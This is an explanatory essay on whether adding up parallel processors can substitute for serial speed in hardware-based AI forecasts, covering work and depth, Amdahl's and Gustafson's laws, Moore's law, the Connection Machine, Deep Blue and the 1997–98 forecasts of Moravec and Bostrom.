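# Whether parallel compute can stand in for serial speed in forecasts of AI

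## Serial speed, parallel compute and what a forecast assumes about them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from hardware. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a machine would need to match a human brain, then uses the rate at which computers are improving to predict the year they will reach that number. For a machine with one processor, operations per second is a measure of how fast it runs. But large computers have many processors, and forecasters usually add up what each could do on its own and treat the sum as the speed of one very fast computer.

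Treating parallel compute as a substitute for serial speed is a good approximation for some tasks, but for others on the same machine it is wrong by a factor of fifty or more. The error depends particularly on how much of the task has to happen in order.

Serial speed is how fast a machine carries out steps that must follow one another. Parallel compute is the computing power that comes from running many processors at the same time. The processors may sit in one cabinet or form a cluster, which is a set of ordinary computers or chips working on one task over a network. Throughput, the measure used in most hardware forecasts, is the total number of operations the processors complete per second. Latency is the time it takes for one step, or one message between processors, to finish. Adding a second identical processor doubles throughput but doesn't change the latency of each step.

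### Work and depth

Suppose a shopkeeper wants the total of sixteen receipts. She can keep a running total, adding the second receipt to the first, the third to the result, and so on. This method takes fifteen additions. It also takes fifteen steps, because each addition needs the result of the one before, so a helper with a second calculator couldn't make it faster.

If she has eight helpers, each one first adds a pair of receipts, which leaves eight subtotals. Four helpers then add those in pairs, two helpers add the four results in pairs, and one last addition gives the total. There are still fifteen additions (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but they take only four steps.

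*Parallel Algorithms*, by the computer scientists Blelloch and Maggs, illustrates work and depth with a sum of sixteen numbers. Work is the total number of operations in a computation, here fifteen additions whether the numbers are added one at a time to a running total or in pairs. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, here fifteen for the running total and four for the pairing. Speedup is the time on one processor divided by the time on many, so eight processors adding in pairs achieve a speedup of 15/4, or 3.75. Their parallel efficiency, the speedup divided by the number of processors, is about 47%, because at least half of them are idle from the second step on.

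Depth depends on the method as well as the problem, so it's easy to overestimate. Blelloch and Maggs give the example of mergesort, which sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. Two processors can sort the halves at the same time. But if one processor then does each merge in sequence, the final merge has to pass through the whole list, and the possible speedup grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Doing the merges in parallel too removes most of that bottleneck. Parallel processing can also speed up finding the end of a list in which each entry points only to the next one. If every entry repeatedly replaces its pointer with a copy of the pointer held by the entry it points to, the reach of each pointer doubles every round, and a million entries all find the end in about twenty rounds. A task often seems serial only because nobody has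 found a shallow method yet, although theorists believe that for some classes of problems there is none.

Given the work W and the depth D, how long does a machine with P processors take? It can't take fewer than W/P steps, since P processors complete at most P operations per step. It can't take fewer than D steps either, since the longest chain has to run in order. In the other direction there is a guarantee, which goes back to a lemma that Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved in 1974. Together they give

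max(W/P, D) ≤ running time ≤ W/P + D.

The upper bound holds for any "greedy" schedule, meaning one that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready for it. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) give a short proof. In a step where at least P operations are ready, every processor is busy, which can happen at most W/P times before the work runs out. In a step where fewer are ready, the processors complete all of them, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so this can happen at most D times. The total is therefore at most W/P + D steps, which is the upper bound. Westrick (2025), in *Lecture 2 Notes*, adds that the upper bound is never more than twice the lower one, so a greedy schedule takes at most twice as long as the best possible schedule.

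Under the bounds, one processor would need a trillion steps for a computation with a trillion operations (W = 10^12) and a longest chain of a million (D = 10^6).

| Processors | W/P | Running time in steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion to 1.001 billion | 999 to 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million to 2 million | 500,000 to 1 million |
| 2 million | 500,000 | 1 million to 1.5 million | 667,000 to 1 million |
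| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million to 1.001 million | 999,000 to 1 million |

Adding up the processors' speeds is almost exactly right for a thousand processors, but may be off by a factor of two for a million. Doubling the machine to two million processors saves no time if the computation was already finishing in a million steps, and at least a quarter of the time if it was taking the full two million. Further processors can then cut the time by at most a third, because no machine finishes in fewer than a million steps. Even the billion-processor machine is only about as fast as the best case for a million. The speedup from adding processors is limited to W/D, which computer scientists call the parallelism of the computation. Doubling the speed of each processor, by contrast, would have halved every running time in the table.

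These bounds are optimistic because Brent left out the time it takes to fetch data and pass messages between processors, and both take time on any real computer. Suppose every step in the million-step chain had to wait for a message, and each message took as long as a thousand operations. The chain would then take as long as a billion operations, and the speedup could not exceed a thousand, however many processors the machine had. But Blelloch and Maggs point out that a machine can often hide latency if the program has many more operations ready than there are processors, since a processor can work on something else while it waits. A shortage of bandwidth, the rate at which processors can put data into the network, is usually much harder to work around.

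People who budget for computers tend to think in terms of work, partly because a machine's price is roughly proportional to its number of processors. Blelloch and Maggs argue that the cost of a computation is therefore roughly proportional to processors multiplied by time. Depth matters when somebody is waiting for the answer. Their example is a weather forecast, which is useless if it finishes after the weather it predicts. More money always buys more work, but it shortens the wait for a deep computation only if faster processors are for sale or someone finds a method with a shorter chain of dependent steps.

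### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

Programmers seldom know the exact depth of a real program. What they can do is time it and see how much of the running time resists being spread out. That share is the serial fraction, s. If the whole job takes one unit of time on one processor, the serial part still takes s on a parallel machine, and the rest takes (1 − s)/P. This gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P).

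As the number of processors P grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, where s is the fraction of the program that must run serially. The University of Washington course text *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* shows that a program that is 10% serial can never run more than ten times faster.

The law takes its name from Amdahl (1967), a paper by an IBM engineer that contains no equations and defends the single processor against proposals to connect many together. For about ten years, some 40% of the instructions that programs executed had been for managing data, or "housekeeping". Amdahl thought a dedicated system might cut this share by a factor of two, but almost certainly not by three. Because the housekeeping also seemed to be inherently sequential, it would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the sequential rate. He also thought parallel machines used hardware less efficiently. Two processors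 sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, whereas a rule of thumb then in use promised four times the performance from a single processor with twice the hardware.

Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. These were for simulations of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, respectively. The serial fractions were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

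Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone outside academic research takes a problem of fixed size and runs it on more and more processors. People who get a bigger machine run a bigger problem, for instance a simulation on a finer grid, and they choose the size so that the run still ends in a reasonable time. So he held the running time constant and let the problem grow, which gives Gustafson's law:

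speedup = s + (1 − s)P.

With s = 5% and P = 1,000, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about 20 and Gustafson's law gives about 950. Both are correct, though they seem to contradict each other.

To illustrate Amdahl's law, suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are serial work. A thousand processors cut the other 95 hours to about six minutes, but the 5 serial hours remain, so the job takes about 5.1 hours, a speedup of about 20 times. To illustrate Gustafson's law, suppose a job takes 100 hours on a thousand processors, with only one processor working for 5 of those hours and all of them working for the other 95. A single processor would need 5 + 95,000 hours, about 950 times as long.

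Amdahl's "5% serial" is a share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's is a share of the running time on a thousand. Measured on one processor, the serial part of Gustafson's larger job is 5 hours out of 95,005, or about 0.005%, and with that value Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950. Gustafson challenged an assumption about what people do when they get a bigger machine, not the algebra.

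Gustafson's law assumes that the serial part of a program stays the same size as the problem grows. Gustafson found this to be true, as a first approximation, of things like loading the program and reading data in and out. The law also works if the serial part grows more slowly than the rest, and the University of Washington text lists computer graphics and deep neural networks as fields that have benefited from this. But some ways of enlarging a problem also lengthen the chain of steps that must run in order. Gustafson mentions that users adjust both the grid and the number of time steps in a simulation. A finer grid adds points that can be updated in parallel, while more time steps usually make the chain longer, because each step starts from the state the last one left.

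Gustafson's law doesn't help someone who needs the original 100-hour job done in an hour, and this limitation matters most for forecasts of AI. A forecast that a bigger computer will run a bigger program in the same time relies on Gustafson's case. But predicting that a machine that thinks at human speed will think a thousand times faster means running the same program in less time. That is Amdahl's case, in which even a small serial fraction severely limits the speedup.

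### Three things called Moore's law

The rate of improvement in a hardware forecast nearly always comes from Moore's law, and that name covers at least three different trends.

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. It was then about 50, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His claim was about manufacturing costs, and he mentioned speed only in passing, noting that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area.

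*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi) traces how the meaning of the law then changed. In 1975 Moore slowed the rate to a doubling about every two years. In the 1980s people usually said that the number of transistors doubled every 18 months. By the early 1990s the same 18 months had become the doubling time of processor power, and later that decade it became the doubling time of the computing power available at a fixed cost. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the 18 months came from a separate prediction about chip performance by David House, an Intel executive. Mollick (2006) concludes that there were several laws, one replacing another as the industry changed, and that these revisions made the law look so accurate. Tuomi goes further and argues that the common versions never fitted the data. A doubling time in a forecast is therefore a rough number, even when the forecast specifies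 what is doubling.

The three trends differ greatly in how they affect parallelism. When processor speed doubles, every program finishes in half the time, however deep it is. When price-performance (the computing power a fixed sum buys) doubles, the buyer may just be getting two processors for the price of one, which doubles P and leaves D unchanged. Higher density could have either effect, since chip designers can use the extra transistors to make one processor faster or to add another.

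Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, noted that density and speed had been so closely correlated that the distinction between them had made little difference. He later chose price-performance as the measure that matters for forecasts of AI. A forecaster who uses that measure assumes that the programs in question have enough parallelism to use all the compute the money buys.

### How a factor becomes a number of years

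If the bet is wrong, how wrong is the date? Call the sum of all the processors' speeds the nominal power of a machine. Its effective power on some task is the speed of the single processor that would finish the task in the same time. If nominal power doubles at a steady rate, a machine that delivers half of it reaches any given level one doubling later, and a machine that delivers a quarter reaches it two doublings later. In general:

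delay = doubling time × log2(nominal power / effective power).

Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, a large error in that estimate moves the date by only a few years. Bostrom considered the possibility that his upper estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times too low and wrote that correcting it would add only "three to five years" to the date. This matches the formula, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years at 12 months each and 5 years at 18 months. *Moore's Law*, lecture material on a University of Missouri–St. Louis page, shows how more machines can replace years of waiting. Someone who needs a computation to run ten times faster can wait six to eight years for a faster processor or, if the computation can be divided, split it over ten machines today.

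With the thousand processors above and a doubling time of 18 months, the forecast is about six weeks late if the effective power is 950, and about eight and a half years late if it is 20. An error of eight and a half years is substantial, but perhaps smaller than one would expect from a fifty-fold mistake, and a forecaster with wide error bars could tolerate it.

The delay stays at eight and a half years, however, only if efficiency stays constant. If a parallel machine delivers 10% of its nominal power at every size, for example, effective power grows as fast as nominal power, and every date in the forecast moves five years later.

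The case is different when speedup has a ceiling. Suppose 5% of a task is serial, and the task and the speed of each processor stay fixed. A machine with 1,024 processors gives a speedup of 19.6. Ten more doublings, which take fifteen years, bring it to just over a million processors and a speedup just under 20. Nominal power has gone up a thousandfold and effective power by about 2%. The formula still produces a delay, but the delay is now more than 23 years and grows by another 18 months every 18 months. If the forecast requires the effective power of 30 processors, adding processors will never provide it. Either the processors themselves must speed up or someone must find a less serial way of doing the task.

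Between a fixed delay and a hard ceiling, there are cases where the delay grows with the length of the forecast. For example, if effective power grew only as the square root of nominal power, each doubling of effective power would take two doublings of nominal power, and a level the forecaster expected in 20 years would arrive in 40. It can be hard to tell which case applies from a few data points on small machines. The first row of the table above shows near-perfect efficiency and no sign of the ceiling that appears further down.

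A forecaster who converts a total of operations per second into a date has to answer three questions, explicitly or implicitly. Does a parallel machine deliver its nominal power when its processors have to wait for data and for each other? Can programs that show general intelligence use that power, or does thinking involve long chains of steps that must run in order? Once AI systems do research themselves, can many AI workers replace one faster worker?

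## Before 1997: slow neurons, the Connection Machine and Deep Blue

The brain is the oldest evidence that many slow processors can produce intelligence. A neuron responds in milliseconds, while the components of a 1980s computer switched in nanoseconds, about a million times faster. Yet people recognised faces and followed speech far better than any program did. Whether computers could do the same with many slow processors was at first a mathematical question. By the early 1990s it was also a practical one, because engineers had built machines with thousands of processors and researchers had tried to run AI programs on them.

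### The hundred-step argument

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people can recognise a picture or a word in a few hundred milliseconds, while a single neuron takes a few milliseconds to collect signals from other neurons and send out its own. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons take part.

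The best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were much less general, according to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a paper on brain-like models. Knight, another computer scientist, also arrived at a hundred steps, allowing only a tenth of a second for understanding a sentence or a visual scene and only a millisecond per step. The figure is rough, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, brains would still need far fewer steps than programs.

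Those hundred steps can involve an enormous amount of work. If all of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons took part in every step, which is surely an overestimate, they would perform ten trillion updates. A single processor doing a billion updates per second would need almost three hours to do what a person does at a glance. But few of these operations have to happen one after another. A neuron adds up signals from thousands of others, and adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 steps, so a hundred neuron steps correspond to perhaps 1,400 additions in sequence.

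This argument is strong for fast perception. Brains use a shallow method, so one must exist, even if nobody knows what it is. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* points out that only a few bits can pass from one neuron to another in the time available, so neurons can't send each other complex structures, and the important information must be in the connections. People spend years acquiring those connections, and the hundred steps include none of that time.

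It's less clear that the chain runs straight from the eye to the answer. A neuron can give most of its information about a face within a few tens of milliseconds. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) questioned whether this leaves the brain no time for feedback, using a model of a memory network whose neurons also send signals sideways to each other.

The hundred-step argument constrains reasoning much less. At 200 steps per second, an hour of thought has room for 720,000 serial steps, and a month of full-time work for more than 100 million. Nobody knows how many of those steps depend on each other. Someone who tries ten approaches to a proof, one after another, could perhaps have given them to ten people. But the argument's only limit on how many serial steps a task needs is the number that fit in the time people take, and for a proof that took a month, that limit is too high to be useful.

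The roboticist Hans Moravec, replying to Anders Sandberg's comments in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), described the brain as "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", which limits the solutions open to it. He thought robots with fast serial processors would not have that problem.

### Deciding whether a figure is connected

Some visual questions are hard to answer in a few parallel steps, such as whether a black figure on a white grid is in one piece. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied this question in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), a book about one of the simplest kinds of neural network.

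A perceptron has many detectors that work at the same time. Each takes some of the picture's points as input and outputs yes or no. A final unit adds up the weighted results and outputs "connected" if the total is above a threshold. The perceptron's order is the largest number of points that any one detector uses. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron of bounded order can decide connectedness for pictures of every size. Naskrecki, in lecture slides on their book, states that the order must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. With a hundred times as many points, this minimum is ten times as high.

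A simple proof covers the case where each detector sees only a small patch of the picture. It uses a figure with three long horizontal lines. At the left end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line, and a bar at the right end does the same. If both bars join the middle line to the same outer line, the other outer line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If one bar is at the top and the other at the bottom, all three lines are connected.

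When both bars are at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the total must not exceed the threshold. Moving either bar down on its own connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, moving both bars down adds the two increases together and raises the total even higher. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, even though it is in two pieces again. Adding more detectors of the same kind would not prevent this error.

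A serial program can do this easily. It starts at any black point, steps to neighbouring black points, marks each one it reaches, and then checks whether any black points are still unmarked. People seem to do something similar. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral patterns, only one of them in a single piece, and most readers have to follow the lines to find out which. Following them takes longer than the half-second or so of the hundred-step argument.

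The result depends on the exact question, though. Doroudi recalls in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that Minsky and Papert found, to their surprise, that a perceptron can detect connectedness if the figure has no holes. It can do this because of a formula that goes back to Euler. The number of black points, minus the number of neighbouring black pairs, plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. Without holes, this total is the number of pieces, and no detector has to look at more than four points.

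Minsky and Papert wanted a general theory of the trade-off between serial and parallel computation, and in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* they hoped to find an "exchange-cost curve" between the two. They noted that a machine could examine every possible separating curve in parallel instead of tracing paths through the figure, but they expected this to be "superbly costly". In *Perceptrons* they wrote that nobody knew how much parallel machines could speed up computations in general.

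Later networks avoided the theorem's limit by adding layers. A unit in a later layer takes its inputs from units in earlier layers, so it can respond to a pattern across the whole picture even if every unit has only a few inputs. Ballard (1987) called these internal units crucial because they let a network encode regularities that involve many inputs. Naskrecki points out in *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* that researchers in 1969 had no efficient way to train such networks. Many people also wrongly thought that the theorem, which was about one layer of detectors, applied to neural networks in general.

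But the extra layers add depth, and shortening a serial computation this way can take far more total work. For a picture of 100 by 100 points, the network could have a unit for every pair of black points that switches on if the two are neighbours. In each later round, a pair's unit switches on if some third point is within reach of both. The reach doubles every round, as it did for the list in which every entry points to the next, so 14 rounds are enough for 10,000 points. But each round may have to check 10,000 possible third points for each of 50 million pairs, while tracing the figure serially takes about 40,000 checks. The network shortens the chain from tens of thousands of steps to a few dozen, but does more than a hundred million times the work.

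Other designs are less wasteful. *On Connectedness* describes a network of oscillators in which all the points of one piece oscillate together and separate pieces fall out of sync. Some parallel algorithms need only a little more work than tracing, but they rely on any processor being able to fetch data quickly from any other.

### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis began designing a machine of that kind at MIT in 1980. He took the brain as his model, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*. His company, Thinking Machines, introduced the CM-1 commercially in 1986 and its successor, the CM-2, in 1987. The Encyclopedia of Parallel Computing's *Connection Machine* describes the CM-1 as a machine for AI.

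A full-sized Connection Machine had 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time. Tucker and Robertson report in *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* that a CM-1 processor took about 24 microseconds to add two 32-bit numbers. Together the processors did two billion such additions per second, or 2,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), but that is only about 30,000 per second for each processor. Every processor carried out the same instruction at the same time on its own data. A processor could skip an instruction, but it couldn't run a different one in the meantime.

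The processors had two main ways of exchanging data. If the data lay on a grid, all the processors could simultaneously pass a value to their neighbours in the same direction. For any other pattern, a processor attached an address to its message, and a router passed it from chip to chip. The 4,096 chips, each with 16 processors, formed a hypercube, a network in which each chip had direct links to 12 others and a message could reach any chip in at most 12 hops. The grid was about six times faster than the router for simple, regular patterns.

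The CM-2 kept this basic design but had sixteen times as much memory. Buyers could also add a floating-point chip for every 32 processors to do arithmetic on decimal numbers.

### Moravec's trial in 1992

During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, Moravec tried to run one of his robot programs on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of the full size. The program mapped the robot's surroundings by entering sensor evidence, which lay along rays, into a grid. He tried about half a dozen ways of fitting the program to the machine but never got more than about 40 MIPS of effective power, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation, a Sparc-2.

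He blamed communication delays. The program used two separate grids and repeatedly had to align them in different ways. Each new alignment sent values to different places, so the fast grid connections between neighboring processors were not enough. Because all the processors ran in lockstep, they could do little useful work while they waited.

Moravec got 40 MIPS out of a nominal 125, a parallel efficiency of 32%. The nominal figure is the CM-1's rating of 2,000 MIPS scaled down to 4,096 processors. The CM-2's redesigned processors were probably somewhat faster, so the true efficiency may be lower. It would be much lower if nominal power included the floating-point chips. TOP500's *The Thinking Machines Corp. CM-2* (1995) puts these at 7 million operations per second each, or about 900 million for the 128 chips in a machine of this size. The University at Buffalo's *The Connection Machine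 CM-2* gives a peak of 32 billion for the full machine, or 2 billion for a sixteenth of it.

| Basis for nominal power | Nominal power (millions of operations per second) | Share delivered | Delay at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit additions, at the CM-1's rate | 125 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Floating-point chips, TOP500 | 900 | 4% | 6.7 years |
| Floating-point chips, University at Buffalo | 2,000 | 2% | 8.5 years |

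The 32% is the fairest figure, because the other rows compare ordinary instructions with floating-point operations, and Moravec doesn't mention using the floating-point chips. But someone forecasting from the machine's advertised peak could easily have started from one of the larger numbers.

Even 32% efficiency was poor in practice because the processors were so slow. At full efficiency, 4,096 of them would have matched about six Sparc-2s. Delays reduced that to two, and Moravec thought it "far better, cheaper and more convenient" to use two Sparc-2s. He was recalling one program six years later, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. But he added that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use.

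The same machine did well on other problems. Moravec called it very good for cellular automata and finite element calculations, in which each point of a grid mostly needs data from its neighbours. The Encyclopedia of Parallel Computing credits the CM-2 with performance records in numerical work. Gustafson also got his near-perfect speedups on 1,024 processors with physical simulations. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays. He couldn't routinely control a robot that way, because the workstations' owners complained when their machines slowed down.

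Moravec also saw a problem unrelated to parallelism. In his experience, special-purpose machines for robot vision took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power more cheaply. The next Connection Machine, the CM-5, connected ordinary Sparc processors through a more flexible network and would have suited his program better. But the smallest one cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford.

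### How Deep Blue divided its search

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, is the best-known success of parallel compute in early AI. To choose a move, it considered each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, to a depth measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

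Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains how Deep Blue split up a 12-ply search. One of its 30 workstation processors searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 then searched four plies further, which multiplied the number by another thousand. Custom chess chips, 16 to each processor, searched the last four plies and then followed any exchanges of pieces to their end. Software on the processors covered two thirds of the depth but handled less than 1% of the positions.

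This arrangement needed little communication. A chip received a position and could search a thousand or more positions below it before returning a result. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so one request to a chip could replace 40 million instructions. Moravec's program had no such long stretches of independent work.

Even so, chess programs can't search all their branches independently without becoming far less efficient, because they rely on alpha-beta pruning, which uses results from one branch to skip parts of others. Suppose the computer has found that its first candidate move keeps the game level. If the opponent can answer the second candidate by winning the queen, the computer can drop that candidate without looking at the other replies. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning lets it search about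 twice as deep. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu calculated that pruning made its search up to 40 billion times faster.

Pruning makes the search partly serial, because the computer needs a score for the first move before it can decide which other moves to drop. If 30 processors start on 30 moves at the same moment, that score isn't available yet. The processors can either wait for it or search positions that a single processor would have skipped. A search without pruning would keep all the chips busy but waste much more of their work.

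The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and 30 processors, according to Hsu, who designed the chips. His figures are more reliable than those in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which gives 256 chips and 32 processors, or Halfhill's article in *Byte*, which also gives 32 processors. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so the whole machine had a peak speed of about a billion. It sustained 200 million, or about 20% of its peak. With 256 chips, the same sustained speed would have been roughly 35% of the peak.

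The 20% figure overstates the speedup, since it counts every position the chips examined, including those a single chip would have pruned. On the other hand, Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

Deep Blue therefore seems to have used its processors no more efficiently than Moravec's CM-2, whose 4,096 one-bit processors, at a third of their combined speed, matched two workstations. Deep Blue succeeded because each of its processors was extremely fast at the one thing it had to do. Hsu estimated that a single chess chip did the work of a computer running 100 billion instructions per second, and even a fifth of the combined speed of 480 such chips was far more than any other chess machine had.

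### Chess and general intelligence

Hsu's account gives several reasons not to attribute the victory to speed. In the first match, in 1996, Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that computing speed alone was not enough, and for the 1997 chip he put chess knowledge first and speed second. In early tests, a hardware fault slowed a single chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games against two of the best commercial programs.

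It is also unclear how much the last few hundred chips added. Deep Blue Jr., a version that ran on one workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, which put its rating above 2700, among the top ten players in the world. The full machine, with at least thirty times as many chips, performed at about 2875 against Kasparov, but over only six games, and Hsu warned against taking that rating too seriously.

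Moravec thought the match was evidence about intelligence. He estimated Deep Blue's chess-playing power at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could use a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess. No independent measurement supports the fraction for Kasparov, so its agreement with the fraction for Deep Blue is weak evidence. The 3 million figure also depends on how many instructions are counted per chess position. Moravec used 16,000, and Hsu's figure of 40,000 would raise the estimate to 8 million MIPS.

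Moravec said that the figure applied only to chess. For general purposes, he put Deep Blue at about a thousand MIPS, a three-thousandth of that figure. Kasparov reported signs of an "alien intelligence" in the machine's play, and Moravec took such impressions seriously because he judged intelligence by performance rather than mechanism. According to Moravec, the team that built Deep Blue did not claim it was intelligent.

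Chess also suits parallel machines unusually well. The rules are exact, a position takes up very little memory, and a processor can work out what happens after a move without information from the outside world. A robot building a map has none of these advantages. People don't play chess by searching like this. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compared Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second with about two for Kasparov. Parallel search made up for whatever Kasparov did instead, but only in a game where a machine could search a hundred million times as many positions.

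The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection. Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with computing power included chess, speech recognition and image analysis. Hanson argued that many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they thought processing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and success at chess is not much of a guide to those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and accumulated knowledge.

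Hsu thought his methods could succeed at shogi, a Japanese game related to chess, but might not succeed at Go in the near future.

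## 1997 to 2001: forecasts that added processors together

In 1997, Moravec and Bostrom each wrote a paper predicting when computers would have as much computing power as a human brain. Moravec expected this in cheap computers in the 2020s, and Bostrom expected it in the largest supercomputers, perhaps as early as 2004. Both added up the speeds of thousands of processors, although five years earlier Moravec's program had achieved only about a third of a Connection Machine's nominal power.

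### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, because engineers had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

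1 million patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The weakest step is the scaling from retina to brain. In the same round of commentary as Hanson, Anders Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts. He wrote that Moravec's estimate was too small, but by his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. He separately estimated 10 billion MIPS from the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution could just as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size. He conceded that the retina might be either more or less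 efficient than the rest of the brain.

The highest of these figures is 10,000 times the lowest, a difference of about 13 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months per doubling. Most plausible losses from parallel processing would add far less time.

All of these figures estimate work per second and leave out depth. Edge detection is very shallow because no patch has to wait for another, so a million processors could match the retina even if each ran only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec multiplied by 100,000 to get a total for the whole brain, including whatever parts people use to work through a proof, but that total doesn't show how much of the work has to happen in order.

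A machine that runs at 100 million MIPS has to carry out many instructions at once. A single processor handling them one at a time would have a hundredth of a trillionth of a second for each. Light travels about three micrometres in that time, which was roughly the size of the finest details on a chip in the mid-1970s.

This is compatible with Moravec's remark that the brain is stuck with slow components while robots have fast serial processors, if a robot has many processors and each is much faster than a neuron. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing one step for each in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't imitate a fast one on a long chain of dependent steps. So a machine with the brain's total computing power and far fewer, faster processors should be able to keep up with the brain on any chain of dependent steps, though it may lose time moving data. Adding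 up processors is therefore much safer when the goal is to match a brain than when the goal is to match a single fast computer.

### From supercomputers to $1,000 machines

Moravec wrote that the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998, which contained thousands or tens of thousands of the fastest microprocessors, could do "a few million MIPS". He put the power available to an individual AI program that year at 500 MIPS. At that speed, 6,000 processors would total 3 million MIPS, so his figure for a supercomputer is about what one would get by adding up the speeds of its processors.

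By this measure the largest machines were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, and Moravec thought their successors in ten years would be more than powerful enough. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

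Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million takes about 17.6 doublings. Starting from 1998, performance would reach that level around 2015 if it doubled every 12 months, 2024 if every 18 months, and 2033 if every two years. Moravec believed the doubling time had recently fallen to 12 months, so his forecast of the 2020s was more cautious than the latest trend implied.

Moravec's forecast started from the typical $1,000 computer of 1998, which had a single processor. But he extrapolated MIPS per $1,000, which can rise through faster processors or through more of them. He expected multiprocessor chips with over 100,000 MIPS within about a decade, and a thousand of those would reach his figure for the brain.

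Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on the paper, thought the hardware might already be affordable. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. Moravec counted 256 of them in Deep Blue, so an engineer could add the equivalent to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and then reprogram the chips for other tasks. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps, as in modems and graphics, but he expected the advantage to be short-lived. Clemmensen's proposal also depends on finding other tasks that divide as neatly as a chess search.

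### Many researchers or larger computers

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on a lack of computing power. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers bought increasingly cheap machines.

Hanson asked whose computer determined how fast AI progressed. If it was the median researcher's, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the power of such machines had stagnated too, but Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990.

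Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. He said that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have increased the computing power of each remaining site a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the field would have gained overall even with that cut.

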